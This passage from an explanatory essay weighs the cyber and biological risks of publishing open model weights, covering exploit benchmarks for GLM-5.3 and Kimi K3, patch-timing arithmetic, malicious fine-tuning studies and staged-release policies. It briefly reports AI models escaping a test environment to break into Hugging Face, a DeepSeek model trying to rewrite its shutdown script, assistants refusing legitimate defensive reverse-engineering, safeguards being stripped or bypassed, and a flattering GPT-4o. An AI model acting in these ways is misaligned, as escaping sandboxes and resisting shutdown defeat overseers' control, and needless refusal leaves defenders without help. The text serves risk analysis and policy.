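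The New York orders therefore controlled what a few named people put on their website. They probably also discouraged American companies from offering the program openly. They did not remove it from the other sites or from anyone's computer. The studios couldn't fix CSS either, because the discs and players already in people's homes depended on it.

A developer that published a model's weights would be in a weaker position than the licensing body in California, because it gave the secret away itself. Legislators could still ban the distribution of a particular dangerous model through a law like the one in New York, and large platforms would probably comply. The effect would resemble a delisting with penalties, at least in countries with the ban.

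### How well the comparison fits

Weights differ from leaked attack code in what a holder can do with a copy, and in what it costs to use.

| | EternalBlue | Mirai's source code | A large open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it works on | Windows machines without one patch | Devices with factory passwords, and later some router flaws | Any task within the model's ability |
| What makes it useless | Installing the patch | New passwords, blocked connections or new devices | No single repair |
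| How a holder can extend it | Find a new flaw and write a new exploit | Add passwords or exploits by hand | Fine-tune it, or connect it to other tools |
| Who supplies the computing power | Mostly the victims, once it is in a worm | Mostly the owners of infected devices | The holder |

EternalBlue stopped working on a computer as soon as its owner installed the MS17-010 patch. Attacking that computer again required finding another flaw, which took rare skill. A model that is good at finding flaws can help with that search. If a software maker patches one flaw the model has found, whoever holds the model can use it to look for another, in the same program or a different one. Kimi K2.7, the open-weight model that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests, remains just as capable after someone fixes the flaw in that demonstration.

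A released model can still become less useful for attacking software. Its abilities stay the same unless the holder trains it further, while defenders can run the same model, or a better one, on their own code and fix the flaws it finds. After a few years, the old model may find few unfixed flaws in a well-maintained program. It would do better against neglected systems, like the many that WannaCry infected through a flaw that already had a patch. Fixing software also doesn't prevent harms that don't depend on a software flaw, such as fraudulent messages or abusive images made from photographs of children.

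Running costs favour the defenders more clearly. WannaCry and Mirai spread at their victims' expense, because each infected machine searched for others to infect. Mirai did this on very weak devices, most of which searched at under 250 bytes per second. A security camera can't run a large language model, so a model can't spread through cameras as Mirai did. Someone who wants to use a model the size of the larger WizardLM-2 must buy suitable computers or rent them for as long as it runs. The cost limits how many attacks the model can work on at once, and a company that rents out the computers might notice the attacks and cut the customer off.

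But that limit applies to the model, not to its output. A criminal might pay for a few days of computing, use the model to find a flaw and write a worm, and then release the worm, which costs nothing to spread. The limit is also weaker for models small enough to run at home, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

A model's activity would also be much harder to filter than Mirai's. In every search message Mirai sent, a number that is normally random matched the target's address. Antonakakis and colleagues would have expected about 86 such messages by chance in the traffic they monitored, and they found 116 billion. They had used the published source code to design their measurements, so its publication helped defenders as well as attackers. A model running on someone's own computer doesn't have to send any traffic. Most people running the same model are also doing something harmless, so an operator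 that found a way to block it would block them too.

A planned release has one advantage over a leak in that the developer chooses the date. Microsoft released its patch a month before EternalBlue leaked, apparently because someone knew the leak was coming. The developer of an open-weight model always knows the release date in advance, and can give software makers and the owners of exposed systems a month or much longer to prepare.

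## Preparing the systems that a released model could attack

The best use of that time may be to give defenders the model. The people who maintain software can use it to find the same flaws an attacker could find with it. If they get it first, they can fix many of those flaws before anyone else starts looking.

The developer first lets a small group of trusted organisations use the new model while it is still hosted. They run it on widely used software, check which of the reported flaws are real, and tell the software's makers. The makers write patches and the owners install them. The developer widens access only after this, and releases the weights publicly last, so that people who gain access later find less to attack.

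This preparation fails if the weights are released before owners finish installing the patches. It can also leave slow owners worse off, because every patch shows attackers where a flaw was. Turning that knowledge into a working exploit used to take rare skill, but recent models have become much better at it. If defenders find and publish thousands of flaws but owners don't install the patches, the next attacker can choose from all of them. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted in April that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months.

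The company that gives defenders early access may also be different from the one that publishes weights. A developer of closed models can discover a new ability first and warn people about it, but it can't control when a competitor publishes a model that is about as good. In 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start, which ended when a Chinese company published the weights of a comparable model.

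### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The company offered the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing rather than putting it on sale. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have it first.

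The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. That figure doesn't measure how many patches were written or installed. An AI model can produce fifty bug reports in an afternoon, but the volunteer who maintains a small software library still has to check each one, write a fix and make sure the fix breaks nothing else.

It is also unclear how much of the total was due to the new model. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits. They could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time. This makes no difference to the owner of a patched server, but if higher spending explains much of the total, defenders and well-funded attackers could have found many of these flaws with older models.

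### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

When Project Glasswing began, no open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview. By June, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together before that date. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The last stage is running any code the attacker chooses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached this stage for none of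 the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards turned off, reached it for 20 on average.

In the other test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. A real network might be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no staff or security software watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

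*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article about Z.ai's next model, took these results as a sign that the alarm about open weights might exceed the threat. That was a fair reading of Kimi K3, but a stronger open-weight model soon followed.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday, August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company warned that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights.

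Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that it had not intended the accompanying jump in the ability to exploit them. Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench gave these scores, which include credit for partial progress:

| Model | Access | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight, June 2026 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight, July 2026 | 32.2% |
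| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight, August 2026 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Hosted | 76.5% |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Hosted, vetted users only | 78.0% |

The best open-weight score had more than doubled in about two months. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, and slower. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that in a six-hour test GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. But GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, 84.5% to 83.8%, on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real.

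Z.ai also tried to help defenders. It said its GLM models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This was much like Project Glasswing, except that the maintainers had two weeks before everyone else got the model.

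Z.ai described safeguards that included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. It released the weights about two weeks after the announcement.

### What the testers found

On September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

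Anthropic published its own assessment on September 29. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, as AsiaOne reports. Each model made 410 attempts, with 50 successes for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos. If Anthropic repeated the test, chance alone could easily change the gap by ten successes, so the two models performed about equally on this measure.

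Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in reporting this because it competes with Z.ai, but other testers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with little trouble.

Irregular, an AI security company, ran GLM-5.3's published weights through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, moved between machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten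 scenarios, though some of them differed from those given to GLM-5.3.

Such scores may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on software it has never seen, such as a company's private code. In another test by Irregular, the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. Code it remembered from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code in this way.

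Together, these results put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April, and well behind later closed models. Defenders with access to those later models can still look for flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss. But defenders had lost most of their head start on the flaws that Mythos Preview could already find and exploit.

### How long the head start lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. AISI measures this lag by matching a new open-weight model with the closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their release dates.

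On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI also found the two models comparable in its own tests. On longer simulated attacks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 only kept up with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has fewer of these simulations. Overall, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

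The open-weight models were cheaper to run as well. One attempt at the simulated company network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Low prices make it easier for a small charity to check its own systems and for a criminal to try many targets.

AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a few weeks later.

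How far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models on cyber depends on the measure. In October, Epoch AI's Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview. CAISI's estimate of four months would put it at about April. Both estimates can be reasonable because they combine different tests, and a model may catch up at building single exploits well before it can carry out a long attack. A defender should probably plan for whichever ability arrives first.

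GLM-5.3's weights were released about 140 days after Mythos Preview was announced. The exposure formula used earlier for software patches gives a rough idea of how much patching owners could do in that time. Suppose again that 5% of systems never get a given patch. The two half-lives below are illustrations, one for owners who update fairly promptly and one for slower owners.

| Time for the number of unpatched systems to halve | Unpatched after 14 days | Unpatched after 140 days | Unpatched at day 140 if patches came out evenly throughout |
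|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 53% | 5% | 19% |
| 60 days | 86% | 24% | 52% |

The 14-day column corresponds to Z.ai's delay. Two weeks is long enough to test a model and to find and fix some urgent flaws, but most slow owners and about half of the prompt ones would still not have installed the patch when the weights came out.

The middle columns are generous, because they assume that every patch was ready on the first day. In practice defenders find flaws throughout the period, and owners have had little time to install the latest patches. If patches come out at a steady rate over *T* days, the average share of systems missing a patch at the end is

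r + (1 − r) × h / (T × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

With *T* at 140 days, this gives the last column. Among slow owners, the average patch from a 140-day programme would be missing from about half the systems that needed it. So it matters a good deal whether defenders do most of their searching in the first month or spread it over five months. It would also help if makers could warn each other and large operators of what is coming, though PHP2Shell showed how quickly a leak can end the advance notice for a particular flaw.

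For some equipment, no realistic head start is long enough. An industry commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight attack tools to do the most damage to devices such as security cameras, door-access panels and building heating controls. Organisations often don't know which of these they have installed, and rarely patch them. The share that never gets a patch may be far above 5%, as it was for the cameras that Mirai infected. Owners have to replace unpatched devices or disconnect them from the internet.

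### Who gains more

Supporters of open weights argue that wide access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. The industry letter of July 2026 made this argument, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example of how closed models can be inadequate for defenders.

That July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate, but both refused much of the work because "their safety guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". The staff then used a version of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out how the intrusion had happened. Safeguards in general have this problem, because a piece of attack code alone often doesn't show who is asking or why.

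Vetted access solves some of this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their models that are best at exploiting flaws. Hugging Face would presumably qualify. A volunteer maintainer or the only IT worker at a small hospital might not qualify, or might not know to apply, and applying during a break-in would be a burden.

The example is a weaker argument for publishing every new model. Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work, and GLM-5.2, which was already public, was good enough. Defenders could still fall back on a useful open-weight model if developers held back the weights of stronger ones until more of the likely targets had patches.

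Attackers are using open models too. Axios reports that researchers at Dream, a security company, found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber capabilities near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Neither the Taiwan attack nor the investigation at Hugging Face shows whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

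Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the industry letter in July in a post for the company. He agreed that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because those likely to misuse a model are mostly not legitimate American businesses. But he thought it at least as likely that wide access to powerful models would help attackers more than defenders, and he wanted testing to settle the question.

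Under this proposal, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei concedes this would work only if other countries, including China, took part, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible because China would benefit too. Anthropic sells closed models and could gain from limits on open ones, although the tests would also apply to its own models and Amodei says protection from competition has never been the aim.

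Whether wide access to a flaw-finding model favours cyberattack or defence probably depends on the target. Google can run a new model on Chrome's code, fix the flaws it finds, and send the patch to most users within weeks without asking them to do anything, so wide access may well favour defence in that case. If an old web application has no maintainer, the same model helps attackers break in faster, and nobody fixes the flaws it finds. Many arguments about open weights and security wrongly treat one of these cases as typical.

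An article in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. On this view, they should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and private systems, because keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

The lag estimates support the first half of this, because if open-weight models follow closed ones within months, owners have to secure their systems whatever any single developer decides. But a delay still helps while they do it. In the illustration with slow owners and patches ready on the first day, a further 30 days would cut the unpatched share from 24% to 18%.

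### Why biology may be different

An old model's hacking skills should become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find, at least in software that somebody maintains. Once a programmer has written a fix, copying it to a million machines takes almost no extra work.

Amodei's main worry about misuse is that this preparation will not happen in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. According to the post, which cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, defence would take several years even in the best case.

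Protecting people from a known virus takes more work than fixing a known software flaw. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine or drug, factories have to make it, and health workers have to get it to people one at a time. The 140 days that defenders had before GLM-5.3 would barely be enough to start this work. A vaccine against one virus may also do nothing against the next. So a model that can help somebody make a viral weapon when it is released may be just as dangerous five years later.

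This is a concern about what future models might do, not a finding about GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. AISI says its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities. An attacker with a model's instructions would also still need to do the laboratory work to make a virus. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, could work against many viruses, and governments can start on them without knowing which model is coming. But these defences would have to be widespread before the weights came out, and they take far longer to put in place than a browser update.

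Filtering the training data works better for biology than for hacking. Amodei mentions work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as another promising method. If a model has worrying abilities in both fields, delaying its release by a few months might be a sensible precaution against cyberattacks but offer almost no protection against a biological attack.

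## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights and still release them later, but it cannot reverse a release, so it needs most of its evidence beforehand. It can test the model after modifying it as a malicious user might, compare the results with what people can already get elsewhere, and allow for improvements that others will make later. It can then decide how much access to give. Before testing, it should write down which findings would stop the release, because it may have announced a launch date by the time the results arrive.

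### Testing the model a malicious holder would use

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how reliably a new model refuses harmful requests. Those results describe the model as released, but a malicious user will modify the model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

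OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with good technical skills, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They also assumed the attacker had OpenAI's own training system. Few criminals have anything comparable, so the study probably overstated what most attackers could have done at the time.

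The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The resulting model refused almost nothing and kept its general ability.

OpenAI's researchers also tried to make gpt-oss better at biology. They trained it to use a web browser while working through a problem, and gave it biology questions from public and private collections. In early trials it had lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

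On one biology test that asks for long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to comply. The fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts on that test but fell well short of them at debugging laboratory procedures. A developer that tested only the released version would have recorded the zero without learning what the model could do after fine-tuning.

Filters around a hosted model can hide problems in the same way. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off.

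Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a broader assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two language models whose weights the American company had recently published. Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it. They also tried harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, each paired with a harmless prompt that looked similar. The company also ran a fine-tuning study of the worst case.

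Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. FAR.AI, which also worked on TamperBench, tested the model on weapons and cybersecurity. Outside testers have less reason to explain away a bad result than a developer that has spent months on a model and wants to release it.

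### Comparing it with what people already have

Both companies based their decisions largely on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. If a fraudster can already download a model that writes convincing phishing messages, another equally good one adds little risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argued for this standard in 2024, but found too little research at the time to estimate marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

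The answer depends on which models are used for comparison. OpenAI used four main ones. Three were open-weight: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fourth, a version of o3 without refusals, stood in for what an attacker might get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

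Overall, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3. In OpenAI's biology tests, it was one point ahead on one test and behind on the others. In four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better at biology than the open-weight models it was compared with, though often only slightly. On the SecureBio tests, it averaged about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was available, and OpenAI published the weights.

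OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models the way it fine-tuned gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what a malicious holder could already do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. The comparison with o3 tends to understate the risk of gpt-oss, because a hosted model's provider can still respond to a jailbreak, so an open-weight model of equal ability can carry more risk.

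Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company did not consider the absence of new dangerous abilities sufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling made existing ones easier to use, for instance because people can customise it or use it with images and sound. A model that matches its rivals on every test but runs on a cheap laptop could give many more people the same abilities.

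A common objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than eight points above the best open-weight model on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on a browser. Kimi K3 would have passed, because its 32.2% was 7.8 points above GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 would have failed, with a jump of 22.2 points. But three successive releases could have gained the same 22.2 points in steps of 7.4, and each would have passed.

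One remedy is to compare every new model with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest rival. Another is to add a fixed limit, as OpenAI did by checking gpt-oss against its High level. According to Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's new policy has its assessors record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to a risk.

Defenders of marginal risk can fairly reply that the developer of the third model in the series can't undo the first two releases, so holding back prevents only the harm from its own 7.4 points. That is true for a single company's decision, but the total increase across the series matters for a government, or for companies that can agree on a common limit, because they could have stopped it earlier.

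### Leaving room for later improvement

A test before release measures what the testers could get the model to do at the time. Anyone who has the weights can keep working on them for years, with training methods, data and tools that don't exist yet.

GLM-5.2 shows how much a released model can improve with more training. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training the same base model further, without a new round of pretraining, so the whole 30-point gain on ExploitBench came from that later training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so other people already had a version of the model Z.ai started from.

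If Z.ai had decided in June never to publish a model that could score 50% on this test, GLM-5.2 would have been eligible for release, with a score less than half the limit. Two months later, further training of the same base model produced GLM-5.3, which would have exceeded the limit. A safe margin would have had to be more than 30 points, perhaps much more, since nothing suggests that GLM-5.3's score is the highest anyone could reach by training that base model.

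Most holders couldn't repeat what Z.ai did. Ordinary criminals don't have its skilled team, large computers or training data. A government might be able to do it, and so might a company that means no harm but publishes its improved version for everyone. A developer can estimate the margin partly from how much its earlier models improved between their first release and the last good version built on the same base. Malicious fine-tuning also covers some of the gap because it includes improvements that are possible today, but the developer should still add a margin for those that become possible later.

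### What the power to withdraw is worth

Economists have a standard way to value the ability to reverse a decision. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 units a year for five years, but with probability *p* it has a flaw that causes harm worth 100 units a year over the same period. After one year the developer learns whether the flaw exists, even if it has not released the model.

If the developer releases now and can't withdraw, it gets the benefits for five years and, with probability *p*, the harm for five years. The expected value is

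50 − 500p

If it can withdraw, a flawed model brings one year of benefit and one year of harm, for a total of −90, and then disappears. A sound model still brings 50. The expected value is

50 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 50 − 140p

If the developer waits a year and releases only a sound model, it gives up the first year's benefit and avoids the harm completely:

40 × (1 − p) = 40 − 40p

| Choice | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 15% |
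|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, no withdrawal | 45 | 25 | −25 |
| Release now, withdrawal possible | 48.6 | 43 | 29 |
| Wait a year | 39.6 | 38 | 34 |

If the chance of a flaw, *p*, is 5%, the maker of a product that can be withdrawn should release it at once, because the expected value is 43, compared with 38 for waiting. The developer of an open-weight model with the same benefits and the same chance of the same flaw should wait, because releasing now is worth only 25. Waiting is better than an irrevocable release when *p* is above about 2.2%, but better than a revocable one only when *p* is above 10%. Being able to withdraw the product is worth 18 here, which is 5% of the 360 that would be lost over four more years at a net loss of 90 a year.

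These figures assume that the flaw is either present or absent, that a year is enough to find out which, that withdrawal works completely, and that the developer cares only about the average outcome. They also give later years the same weight as the first. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real release, and some matter a lot.

The answer depends partly on how long the harm lasts. If the harm halves every year, as it might when defenders patch the software that a model can attack, a flawed model does 194 in total harm instead of 500. At a 5% chance of a flaw, releasing now is worth about 40, slightly more than waiting. If the harm instead lasts ten years while the benefits still end after five, because people have moved to better models, releasing now is worth nothing. This is one reason to be stricter about a model that could help make biological weapons than about one that finds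 software flaws.

The developer also has to learn something by waiting. If it has learned nothing after a year, releasing then is worth 40 − 400p, or 20 at a 5% chance of a flaw, and releasing at once would have been at least as good. At 5%, waiting is worthwhile if it would reveal an existing flaw at least 28% of the time. A developer that waits without running tests, consulting outsiders or watching how similar models fare would have trouble reaching that rate.

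If another company publishes an equally capable model, this developer's own release adds less benefit and less harm. Suppose it would now add only 5 a year in benefits and 10 a year in harm, since criminals already have the other model. Releasing at once is worth 25 − 50*p* and waiting is worth 20 − 20*p*, so waiting is better only if *p* is above about 17%. If benefits and harms both fell by the same proportion, the threshold would stay at 2.2%. So "somebody else will publish one anyway" is a reason to release only if the rival's model replaces more of the harm than of the benefit.

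It is also a weaker reason before the rival has published. Two developers with similar models, each expecting the other to release, may both release at 5%, although it would have been better if both had waited. A government can solve that problem with a rule that covers both, and the companies could try to agree to wait.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They asked when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that people who expect to learn more later should be slower to take the irreversible step, even if they are not averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open in order to learn the quasi-option value. In the example, at a 5% chance of a flaw, waiting a year is worth 38 if people learn the truth in that time and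 20 if they learn nothing, so the quasi-option value is 18.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described a general problem with controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover early and correct cheaply. Patches help software developers correct mistakes after release, but developers who publish model weights lose that ability on the first day, before anyone has come to depend on the model.

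*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, presents a mathematical model of technologies such as generative AI, which raise productivity across many industries but may turn out to be open to disastrous misuse. In this model, society learns about the danger over time, and the best path is to adopt the technology gradually, speeding up as people learn. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more to lose. Companies adopt too fast when they don't bear all of the damage. The paper deals with how widely industries use a technology. Open weights are harder to introduce gradually, because one public copy is enough for everyone, so any gradual stage has to come before publication.

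### Opening access in stages

Waiting doesn't have to mean locking the model away. In a staged release, the developer can learn from real users while it can still withdraw. Suppose the developer in the example hosts its model for the first year. Users get 6 of the 10 in benefits, because they can't run or alter the model themselves, and the provider's safeguards cut the harm from a flaw to 50. If no flaw appears, the developer publishes the weights. The expected value is

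46 − 90p

When *p* is 5%, hosting the model first is worth 41.5, compared with 25 for publishing at once and 38 for waiting without any release. Hosting first is better than immediate publication whenever *p* is above about 1%. The 6 and the 50 are guesses, but hosting first can still be the best option even if hosting is quite a poor substitute for publication.

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiered access to models. Most models would stay open to everyone. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank does with its medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. If no tier were safe enough, the developer would not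 release the model.

The tier for approved researchers is the weakest, as the LLaMA leak showed. Biobanks at least deal with institutions that have signed agreements and would lose access to future data if they broke them. A developer could also require approved researchers to keep the weights on secured computers, which would make leaks less likely but not impossible. It should use this tier only if it would accept the model becoming public.

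Thinking Machines describes monitored access to a hosted model, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders as possible stages. It would move between them by choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". It also points out that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve. The company wants the stages to move quickly, because AI improves so fast that defenders who practise on an old model may learn little of use. Under this rule, a company must still decide how much evidence is enough, and two companies with the same test results could reasonably disagree.

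### Writing down what would stop the release

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing serious risks. The company remains committed to open weights, but the policy describes, apparently for the first time, when it would not publish them. The policy requires separate approvals for offering hosted access to a model and for publishing its weights. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters it uses on its own service.

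DeepSeek's policy for releasing model weights covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. For each risk, the company compares its new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek classifies each risk separately, so a model with ordinary overall scores can still face the strictest rules because of one ability.

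| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below leading closed models | Analysis of how close it is to the company's red lines, safeguards, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Analysis must find, and the company must record, a safe margin below the red lines |

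For L2 models, Cheng reports that DeepSeek will prioritize safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. ChinaTechNews adds that L3 models also need the committee's approval, and that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams.

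GLM-5.3 is another company's model, but it is a useful test case for these tiers. It scored well above Kimi K3 and well below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which would put it in L2. But it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, and that would suggest L3. Its tier would depend on which test the assessors trusted more, and on whether they counted Mythos 5 as a comparison, since only vetted users could access it. The policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis of the margin for its most capable models.

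The policy's status is also in some doubt. The Chinese news site Guancha noticed on December 4 that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to its report *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Guancha gave no reason for the removal and described the contents from copies that users had saved.

To let outsiders check its decision, a developer could write narrower conditions. For example, it could promise not to publish the weights if the model, after a million dollars' worth of malicious fine-tuning, completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in more than two of ten attempts. It could also promise to give software makers 90 days to patch the serious flaws the model had found before publishing. These numbers would be somewhat arbitrary and might need revising as tests go out of date, but outsiders would notice if the developer changed them in the week before a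 launch.

The conditions should also name who can stop the release and give that person a chance to do so before publication. Microsoft's team published WizardLM-2 without the required safety test, and OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. The simplest precaution may be to give the password for publishing to the public download page to someone who does not work on the launch.

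### What governments have proposed

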